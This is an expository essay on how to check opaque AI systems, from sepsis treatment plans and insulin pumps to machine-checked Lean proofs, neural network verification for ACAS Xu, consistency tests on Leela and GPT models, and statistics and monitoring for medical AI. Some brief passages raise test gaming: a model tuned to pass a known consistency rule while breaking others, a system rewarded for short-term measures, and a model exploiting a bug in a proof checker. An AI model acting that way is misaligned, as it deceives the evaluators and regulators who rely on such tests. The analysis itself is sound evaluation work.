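Other researchers have compared AI plans with expert opinion. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians received AI advice when choosing treatments for sepsis cases. Experts had rated the possible treatments for each case, and the highest-rated one counted as optimal. This is a sensible way to study how advice changes doctors' decisions, but it can't show that a plan is better than the experts' favourite, as with diagnosis.

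*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes a "Clinician Turing Test" for an AI system that advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and lung failure. Clinicians try to tell the system's recommendations from treatments that clinicians actually gave. If they can't, the advice is probably not bizarre, which is useful to know before a trial. But a plan that improves on current practice must differ from it, and a perceptive clinician might notice the difference and conclude that the plan came from the AI.

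### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery involves far more decisions than sepsis treatment, but it is much easier to test because a bad dose shows up as high or low glucose within hours. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so an automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the insulin from a pump. Gottesman and colleagues contrast glucose control, which can provide a reward at every step, with sepsis.

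The iLet, made by the American company Beta Bionics, needs only the user's body weight to start. It then works out the insulin doses itself. Instead of counting carbohydrates, users describe a meal as usual, smaller or larger. In the pivotal trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, the Bionic Pancreas Research Group randomly assigned 219 people aged six or over to the iLet and 107 to continue their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. Some people in the second group already used another automated insulin system.

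The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. After 13 weeks, it had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.6. The iLet group did not spend more time with very low glucose. Severe episodes of low glucose were more frequent with the iLet, at 17.7 per 100 person-years compared with 10.8. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but the trial was too small and too short to rule out a real increase.

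The FDA cleared the iLet in May 2023 for people with type 1 diabetes aged six or over. It reviewed the dosing software through the 510(k) route, in a product category it had created in 2019 when it authorised an earlier automated controller, Control-IQ. The rules for that category require evidence of clinical performance, which the trial supplied. The iLet adjusts a user's dosing every five minutes, or about 26,000 times in 13 weeks, and nobody had to decide whether a specialist would have made the same adjustments. The iLet's engineers can describe the control method they designed, but the trial did not depend on their ability to do so.

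HbA1c is a useful early measure because lowering it helps prevent damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, as the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial showed in 1993. Sepsis has no equally reliable early measure. Jeter and colleagues wanted the AI Clinician to be rewarded for restoring blood pressure, which responds to vasopressors almost at once. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term have sometimes reduced survival. A program rewarded for improving those measures might learn to improve them in patients who then die.

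### Testing departures from expert practice

Records can provide fairly good evidence for a plan if it departs from expert practice only where experts already differ. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that records are most reliable for refining existing treatment and less so for discovering new approaches. An evaluator can also judge one decision at a time. If the plan determines only the first dose and the doctors choose the rest, 30% agreement on that dose would leave more than 1,100 of the 3,855 Boston patients in the calculation, instead of 25. The records must still contain whatever influenced the doctors' choice.

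A regulator could require developers to report how many patients effectively contributed to an estimate and to run the same calculation on policies known to be bad. If giving no treatment, for example, scores better than the doctors, the regulator should also disregard the score for the developer's system.

A randomised trial gives the best evidence about a plan that differs from expert practice over many steps. Researchers assign patients to the plan, so they don't need to search for records that happen to match it. They need an outcome that matters to patients, or an early measure that reliably predicts one, and enough patients to detect a realistic benefit. If the AI Clinician reduced deaths from 16.4% to 8%, a trial with about 235 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. For the same chance of detecting a more believable reduction, from 20% to 18%, a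 trial would need about 6,000 in each group.

For safety, doctors in such a trial must be able to overrule the plan, which makes its benefit harder to detect. Suppose following the plan fully would reduce deaths from 20% to 15%, which a trial with about 900 patients in each group could detect. If doctors accept only 40% of the advice and the benefit shrinks in proportion, deaths fall only to 18%, and the trial again needs 6,000 patients in each group. If they accept the advice only when they would have done the same anyway, both groups receive the same treatment and even a huge trial will detect no benefit.

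Researchers could instead randomise patients when the doctor and the plan first disagree on something important, provided that both choices fall within accepted practice. Half the patients would receive the doctor's choice and half the plan's, and the same arrangement would apply to later disagreements. Patients for whom the doctor and the plan agree throughout would not need to take part. If the plan's choice falls outside accepted practice, researchers would first need other evidence that it is safe enough to try.

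## What can be checked when the reasoning cannot?

Nobody can confirm a sepsis treatment plan by looking at it, so it needs a trial. Other answers are easy to confirm. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished one only requires looking once at each row, column and box. The check works equally well whether the solver was an expert, a neural network or someone guessing.

A regulator has much less need to trust the system if every answer can be reliably checked before anyone acts on it. Testing the system on sample cases leaves its performance on the next case uncertain.

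### Answers that come with a certificate

A finished sudoku can be checked on its own, but checking a bare "yes" or "no" requires more information. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that supply this information as a certificate. Given an input x, such a program returns an answer y and a certificate w, and a simple checker accepts y only if w proves that y is correct for x.

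Suppose a hospital wants to divide its patients between two wards so that no patient shares a ward with someone they could infect. A program is given a list of the risky pairs. If it reports that a division is possible, its certificate is the division itself, and the checker confirms that each pair on the list is split.

If the program answers that no division is possible, its certificate is a ring with an odd number of patients, each at risk from the next. In a ring of five, if the first patient goes to ward A, the second must go to B, the third to A, the fourth to B and the fifth to A. But the fifth and first are also a risky pair, and both are in ward A. The checker only has to count the patients in the ring and find each pair on the list. Every impossible case contains such a ring, but the user doesn't need to know this theorem.

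Mehlhorn and Näher came to this approach through a bug. From 1991, their software library LEDA included a program that decided whether a network could be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent them such a drawing of a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw that way. Mathematicians had proved the program's method correct, but someone had made a mistake in programming it. Mehlhorn and Näher then changed the program so that it backed up each "no" by pointing to a part of the network that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

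A certificate can also prove that no better answer exists. Suppose a program arranges four kidney transplants from a list of compatible donor-patient pairs, and each person can take part in only one transplant. If every pair on the list includes at least one of the same four people, a fifth transplant is impossible, so those four names are the certificate.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also prove that any deterministic program can be turned into a certifying one in a weak sense, but their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which nobody has for a typical neural network. Many medical questions have no known certificate. A heat map on a mammogram isn't one, because confirming that the map is genuine would not establish whether the patient has cancer. Even where certificates exist, the user needs a fallback for when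 the checker rejects an answer.

### Checking a plan step by step

A plan can serve as its own certificate if someone has described the task precisely enough. The description, called a model, lists the starting facts, the available actions and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards.

Suppose a hospital robot has to get a drug into a locked ward. At the start, the robot and a door badge are at the front desk, and the drug is in the pharmacy, which is open.

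| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the badge | Robot and badge are at the desk | Robot has the badge |
| 2. Go to the pharmacy | Pharmacy is open | Robot is in the pharmacy |
| 3. Take the drug | Robot and drug are in the pharmacy | Robot has the drug |
| 4. Enter the ward | Robot has the badge | Robot is in the ward |
| 5. Put down the drug | Robot is in the ward and has the drug | Drug is in the ward |

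A plan validator is a program that works through these steps in order. Before each step, it looks up the preconditions in its current list of facts. If they all hold, it updates the list and moves on. After the last step, it checks whether the goal is in the list. If the plan had left out step 1, the validator would have stopped at step 4, because the robot would have had no badge. Checking this plan takes nine lookups, while finding it could mean searching up to 100,000 five-step sequences if the robot could choose from ten actions at each step. Organisers of an international planning competition have long used a validator called VAL to check plans this way, whatever method the competing programs use to find them.

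The validator proves that the plan achieves the goal in the model. The model may still be wrong, for example because the drug spoils outside a refrigerator or the badge has expired. The goal may be wrong too, since leaving the drug on the ward floor would satisfy it. The validator also does not show that the plan is the best one, because a plan with unnecessary trips to the canteen would pass. A validator could confirm that a sepsis plan ends in recovery according to some model of the patient, but that result would be only as reliable as the model.

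### Machine-checked proofs

A theorem in pure mathematics follows from stated axioms and definitions, so its truth doesn't depend on how well a model matches the real world. This makes mathematics the strongest current case for trusting the output of a system that nobody can inspect. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. An author can mark a gap in the proof with the word "sorry", so a reader who wants a complete proof looks for that word and for any added axioms.

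On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

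The warning proved correct within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those that Lean hasn't checked.

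OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. This selection matters for the unchecked manuscripts in the same way that repeated testing matters for device updates. The more attempts a model makes, the more convincing but wrong proofs it will produce. A Lean proof doesn't have this weakness, because the checker rejects a false step no matter how many attempts the model makes, unless the model finds a bug in the checker. That risk is a good reason to keep the checker small.

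People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can obtain a valid proof that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A definition buried several layers down can cause the same kind of mistake. But reading the statements takes far less work than reading the proofs. According to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader of the ten results in an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, has to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

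A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof published beside it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a written proof that used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model produced a valid Lean proof using the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the written one would have accepted a false argument.

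They found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had announced in September that its model had settled whether solutions can break down in finite time, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. At one point the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean result needs five, so the Lean version proves a weaker result there, by a different argument.

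Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who needs only the final theorem loses nothing, but a mathematician who borrows the four-derivative estimate for another problem relies on a step that no machine has checked.

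Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This result concerns all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a few experts can still compare one theorem with its formal version.

In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. It left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, mathematicians outside the committee cannot check the proof.

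### Advice for avoiding collisions

Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions is harder to check than a theorem but easier to check than a treatment plan. Nobody can prove that two aircraft will never collide. But engineers know how aircraft move, so they can simulate the same encounter with different advice, which doctors can't do with a patient.

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules largely by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they wrote down what they wanted and let a computer work out the advice. They specified how aircraft are likely to move and assigned a cost to each bad event, with a very high cost for a near-collision and a low one for disturbing the pilots with an alert. The computer then found the advice with the lowest expected cost in every situation:

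expected cost of advice a in situation s = immediate cost + average, over the situations that may follow, of the lowest expected cost from there.

The computation starts when the aircraft are closest, where the outcome is known, and works backwards about a second at a time. Suppose a near-collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 5. In one situation, the chance of a near-collision is 1 in 1,000 without an alert and 1 in 10,000 with one. The expected penalty is 10 without an alert and 5 + 1 = 6 with one, so the table entry is an alert. If both chances are one-fifth as large, the expected penalties are 2 and 5.2, so the system stays silent. In flight, the sensors measure the other aircraft's position with slight errors, so the system averages over the possible situations.

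The result is a huge table of numbers. An engineer can explain any entry only by saying that it had the lowest expected cost, and may have to repeat the calculation to see why. But the costs and the assumptions about flight are short enough for people to read and argue about.

ACAS X was accepted mainly on how it performed. Its developers built statistical models of aircraft encounters from radar recordings of real traffic, then used the models to generate very large numbers of simulated encounters. They ran each encounter with no system, with TCAS and with ACAS X, and counted how often the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. As an invented example, suppose a million encounters led to 2,000 such near-collisions with no system, 200 with TCAS and 120 with ACAS X. ACAS X would then leave 6% of the original risk, compared with 10% for TCAS. The developers also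 counted alerts, because pilots who get too many may stop responding to them.

A simulation's results depend on its assumptions about people. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed its collision-avoidance system (TCAS) and the other obeyed a controller whose instruction contradicted its own TCAS. Simulated pilots therefore sometimes have to respond slowly to TCAS advice or ignore it.

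Flight tests show whether the sensors, displays and pilots behave as the simulation assumed, but they can't measure the risk of collision, because even thousands of flights would contain hardly any dangerous encounters. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) flew a prototype of the airliner version of ACAS X in 2013. For ACAS Xu, the version for drones, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) mentions demonstrations on Ikhana, a NASA research drone.

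In the last stage, a committee of RTCA, a US body in which manufacturers, airlines and officials agree on technical requirements, published industry standards for the airliner version in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020. Manufacturers can build their own equipment, but it has to pass the tests in the relevant standard. A regulator doesn't have to judge the logic again for each product.

### Proofs about neural networks

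ACAS Xu's table takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks that imitate the table and together need about three megabytes. The system picks a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at about the same altitude. The network receives five numbers describing distance, angles and speeds, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

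Imitation brings back the problem of opacity, because a network may differ from the table on inputs nobody has tested. But these networks are small enough for mathematical proof. Each has 300 units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For example, a toy network with one such unit might output 3 minus the larger of 0 and x − 1. We can prove that its output is at least 1 for every x from 0 to 3 by splitting these infinitely many inputs into two cases. When x is 1 or less, the output is 3. When x is more than 1, the output is 4 − x, which is at least 1 because x is at most 3.

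With 300 units, each with two cases, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than any computer could list. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that splits a unit into its two cases only when the proof requires it, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. If the method finishes, it either proves that the property holds for every input in the specified range or finds an input that violates the property.

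*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports whether four of the networks satisfy one such property, never outputting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved that two of them do, taking four to six minutes for each, and found a counterexample for each of the other two in under five seconds.

The failures may not be dangerous. Those two networks are for encounters in which the aircraft are still 60 or 80 seconds from reaching the same altitude, so "clear of conflict" could be reasonable advice. In that case, the mistake is in the property, just as a formal statement can fail to express what its author meant. *Reluplex* didn't require this property of either network.

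*DeepSafe* (2017) also needed experts to judge its results. It searched each of 40 groups of similar inputs to one network for a small change that would alter the advice. It found such changes in six groups, and specialists in ACAS Xu judged them to be borderline cases that didn't matter much.

A proof about one network also covers only a single piece of advice, but safety depends on a whole series, because each turn changes the situation the system has to handle next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* calculated every position the two aircraft could reach if they follow the networks' advice, and proved safety for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the drone networks themselves together with the motion of the aircraft, and found encounters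 that end in a collision even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Checking the networks one property at a time had not revealed these collisions.

Size limits the method too. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), while a common type of image-recognition network has 25 million. Later tools can handle networks of that size, but mostly to prove that tiny changes to a particular image won't change the answer. A bigger obstacle for medicine is writing down the property to be proved. Nobody can express "this scan shows a tumour" as ranges for a million pixels, the way "another aircraft is straight ahead" can be expressed as ranges for five numbers.

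### Looking for contradictions

Two answers from the same system may contradict each other even when nobody can state the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for groups of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and test whether the system's answers are related in that way (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*). For example, a forecasting system would contradict itself if it gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage.

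Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any human player, scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Few people can say whether a score of 0.3 is right, but even a beginner can see that some pairs of positions should have the same score. For example, the score should stay the same when a board with no pawns is rotated, or when a player makes the only legal move.

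| Pair of positions | Pairs tested | Scores differ by more than 0.25 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns, rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black exchanged | 400,000 | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

These rates are low, but 0.6% of 200,000 is 1,200 positions in which a beginner could tell that Leela had made a substantial mistake. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the opponent could then force checkmate.

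Giving Leela eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of only three to about 6.6. A targeted search for bad positions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. The attacks on the Go program KataGo also depended on a deliberate search, but those researchers could see who had won, while Fluri and colleagues needed only Leela's own scores.

They ran similar tests on two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asking them to forecast events such as the make-up of the US Senate in 2035. The table gives the share of test items with a strong contradiction. For the last column, they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite.

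| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Two ways of calculating the chance of two events together agree | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the last column still matters to anyone writing an acceptance criterion. The instructions nearly eliminated contradictions of the first kind but did not reduce violations of the other two rules, where the small increases could be due to chance. A manufacturer that knows which consistency rule a regulator will test could make its model follow that rule while it still breaks the others.

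In one test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real defendants, and then to the same defendants with their criminal records made better or worse. It refused bail to 78 of them (5%) but would have granted it if their record had been worse. A worse record should not help a defendant get bail, so this pattern is wrong even though people may disagree about whether any one of them deserved it.

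A contradiction proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one. Passing a consistency test proves much less. A chess program that scored every position as a draw would pass all four tests in the first table, and a forecaster that answered 50% to everything would pass all three in the second. Consistency tests are therefore useful only alongside evidence that the system performs well.

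Tests that change a model's input and compare its predictions could sometimes replace inspection in medicine. Researchers discovered that one pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk because they could read the model. With an opaque model, a tester could have added asthma to each patient's record and checked whether the predicted risk of death fell. This would have exposed the rule, but only if the tester had thought to check asthma.

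## How much testing is enough, and what does monitoring add?

Most medical answers have no checker to confirm each one, so a regulator has to judge a device from a sample of cases. The sample may contain none of the failures the regulator fears most, either because the device never fails that way or because the sample is too small to include an example.

### The rule of three

Suppose a device fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest value that remains possible is the solution of

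(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The IDx-DR trial of eye-screening software enrolled 900 people. If a trial of that size found no examples of some dangerous failure, the failure could still affect one patient in 300, by what statisticians call the rule of three. A national programme that examines two million people a year could then have more than 6,000 such failures annually. To show that the failure affects fewer than one patient in a million, a manufacturer would need three million cases without a failure, about 57 times the number of women in the AI-supported group of the MASAI mammography trial. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million cases.

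Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards n. IDx-DR flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but a perfect score on 16 people can't rule out a miss rate of 17%. (The rule of three gives 19%, which is slightly too high because p is not small here.)

The cases also have to be independent. If a fault depends on the individual camera, a trial in which 900 people are photographed with ten cameras has a sample of ten for that fault, and up to a quarter of all cameras could still trigger it.

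### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA engineers, made this kind of calculation in 1993 for software that controls aircraft. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need about 34 years.

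Engineers often try to reach such targets by combining less reliable parts. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case only once in a million. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can assume this independence, and that showing it would take as much testing as showing the final reliability. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the assumption in 1986 by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A doctor who checks an AI system's answers is a similar backup, and may overlook the same faint tumour that the system missed.

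Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what an assessor should believe after a long run without failures. If the assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of getting through a second year. By the same formula, a system that has succeeded with 900 patients in a row has a 50% chance of succeeding with the next 900, and about one chance in 2,200 of succeeding with the next two million.

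An assessor who trusts the developers could start with a more favourable opinion of the system. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that to end up confident of extreme reliability, the assessor must have been almost that confident before the test. Most of the confidence would then come from the initial opinion.

Many medical devices don't need this level of reliability. IDx-DR misses about one case in eight, and a trial with a few hundred ill patients can measure that rate precisely enough to compare the device with other ways of screening. The 1993 arguments matter when a rare failure would be disastrous, or when one program replaces thousands of clinicians, because every copy of the program makes the same mistakes while clinicians' mistakes vary.

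### Evidence from driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% better would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them.

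American regulators let driverless taxis onto the roads without that proof, and most of the evidence has come from their use. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes in the first 7.1 million driverless miles of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared with human driving. Their peer-reviewed follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Kusano and several co-authors work for Waymo.

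In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published an independent check of Waymo's crash rate. Waymo reports even trivial bumps, while human drivers often don't, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

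With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76% from chance alone. Even if the researchers had wrongly discarded as many crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower. The benefit may vary by city, since Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

The cars have therefore done better than the average driver on city streets, but that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that used a harder comparison, recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. No study has compared Waymo with the best human drivers.

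By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, and its own figures showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Clubic notes that this is too little driving to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of zero would be only borderline evidence that Waymo has a lower death rate.

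A regulator could imitate this history by letting use grow only as fast as the evidence. If a device has handled n patients without a dangerous failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3/n, so the next n patients should suffer no more than about three failures on average. Total use would have to double 12 times to grow from 900 patients to more than three million. Early patients bear more risk than later ones, and the scheme works only if somebody notices each failure and the device stays the same.

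### What an update does to old evidence

Suppose a device has handled three million patients without a dangerous failure, and an update then changes its answer for one patient in 1,000. The old record still applies to the other 999 but does not cover the changed answers. If every changed answer were dangerous, the new version's failure rate would be 1,000 times the limit established for the old one.

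The manufacturer can run both versions on stored cases and check only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on one case in a thousand, three million stored cases would produce 3,000 disagreements. The manufacturer would need to find no dangerous new answers among them to show that such answers affect fewer than one patient in a million. If retraining changes one answer in ten, it would have to check 300,000 disagreements. A change control plan spares the manufacturer a new application, but the old version's record is not evidence about answers that version never gave.

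### Drift and the reports that miss it

Drift can make a device perform worse even when nobody has changed it. One form is covariate shift, in which the inputs change, perhaps because a clinic buys new scanners or starts seeing older patients. The other is concept drift, in which the same inputs come to predict a different outcome, perhaps because a new treatment has made a once-dangerous condition mild.

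Manufacturers can look for covariate shift without knowing the right answers. Afdideh and colleagues tested a detector that compares 34 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, between a reference group and each new batch of patients. For each measurement, it finds the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the reference patients are under 60 and 55% of the new ones are, the gap at age 60 is 15 points. The detector then corrects for making 34 comparisons at once.

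With batches of at least 500 patients, the detector flagged every batch from a different hospital and none from the original one. Two hospitals can differ more sharply than one hospital does from year to year, so slow drift may be harder to detect. The method doesn't cover concept drift, and an alarm shows only that the patients have changed, not that the answers have become less accurate.

Adverse-event reports are a poor substitute for monitoring a device's performance. Suppose a device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and each of 50 clinics sees 20 patients a year with the disease. The average clinic goes from two missed cases a year to four, which could easily be chance, while the total across all clinics rises from 100 to 200. Each miss also looks like the misses the manufacturer disclosed from the start. Babic and colleagues (cited by Afdideh and colleagues) found 943 adverse events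 for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing them.

A sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, shows how long poor performance can go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, which the FDA had not reviewed. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had it. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation (0.5 is no better than chance).

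The same hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, when Covid changed its mix of patients and the model began raising false alarms. The staff noticed that sudden change because the alarms interrupted their work, but the missed cases were found only through a research project.

Recalls deal with more obvious faults. In 2025, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, which suggests better testing beforehand would have prevented some. The low number of recalls is only mildly reassuring, since a company recalls a device only after someone has found the fault.

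Hospitals could check their predictive models for problems themselves, but many don't. Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of the US hospitals in a national survey used such models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias.

### The FDA's unfinished guidance

In January 2025, the FDA published 67 pages of draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The guidance covers monitoring after release, and Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency specifically asked for comments on its approach to this monitoring.

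The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its second-priority list. In April 2026 the head of the agency's device centre said it still planned to issue a final version (MedTech Dive, 2026). The FDA has since moved the guidance to the top-priority list for the fiscal year that began on 1 October (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

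On 30 September 2025, the agency also asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Its questions covered which measures and data sources to use, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device changes over time. The request for information imposed no new duties on manufacturers.

In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images, the FDA considers accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists the monitoring options as repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance.

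Repeating a benchmark would reveal that a supplier had changed the underlying model, but not that the patients had changed, because an unchanged model would score about the same on the same questions. If clinicians review 300 outputs and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, provided they would recognise an error.

### Who reports an error that nobody recognises?

The FDA acknowledges in its paper that some users may be unable to identify wrong outputs, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). When a system outperforms the average expert, these users can include qualified clinicians as well as patients.

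Suppose a clinician is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a system in 99%, with unrelated errors. In 1,000 cases they will disagree on about 108, and the system will be wrong in about nine of those. A clinician who reports every disagreement will therefore be mistaken about 11 times out of 12. If the system improves to 99.9%, it will be wrong in only about one disagreement in 110. Clinicians would then have good reason to stop reporting, and manufacturers to stop reading the reports. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so the clinician has no disagreement to report.

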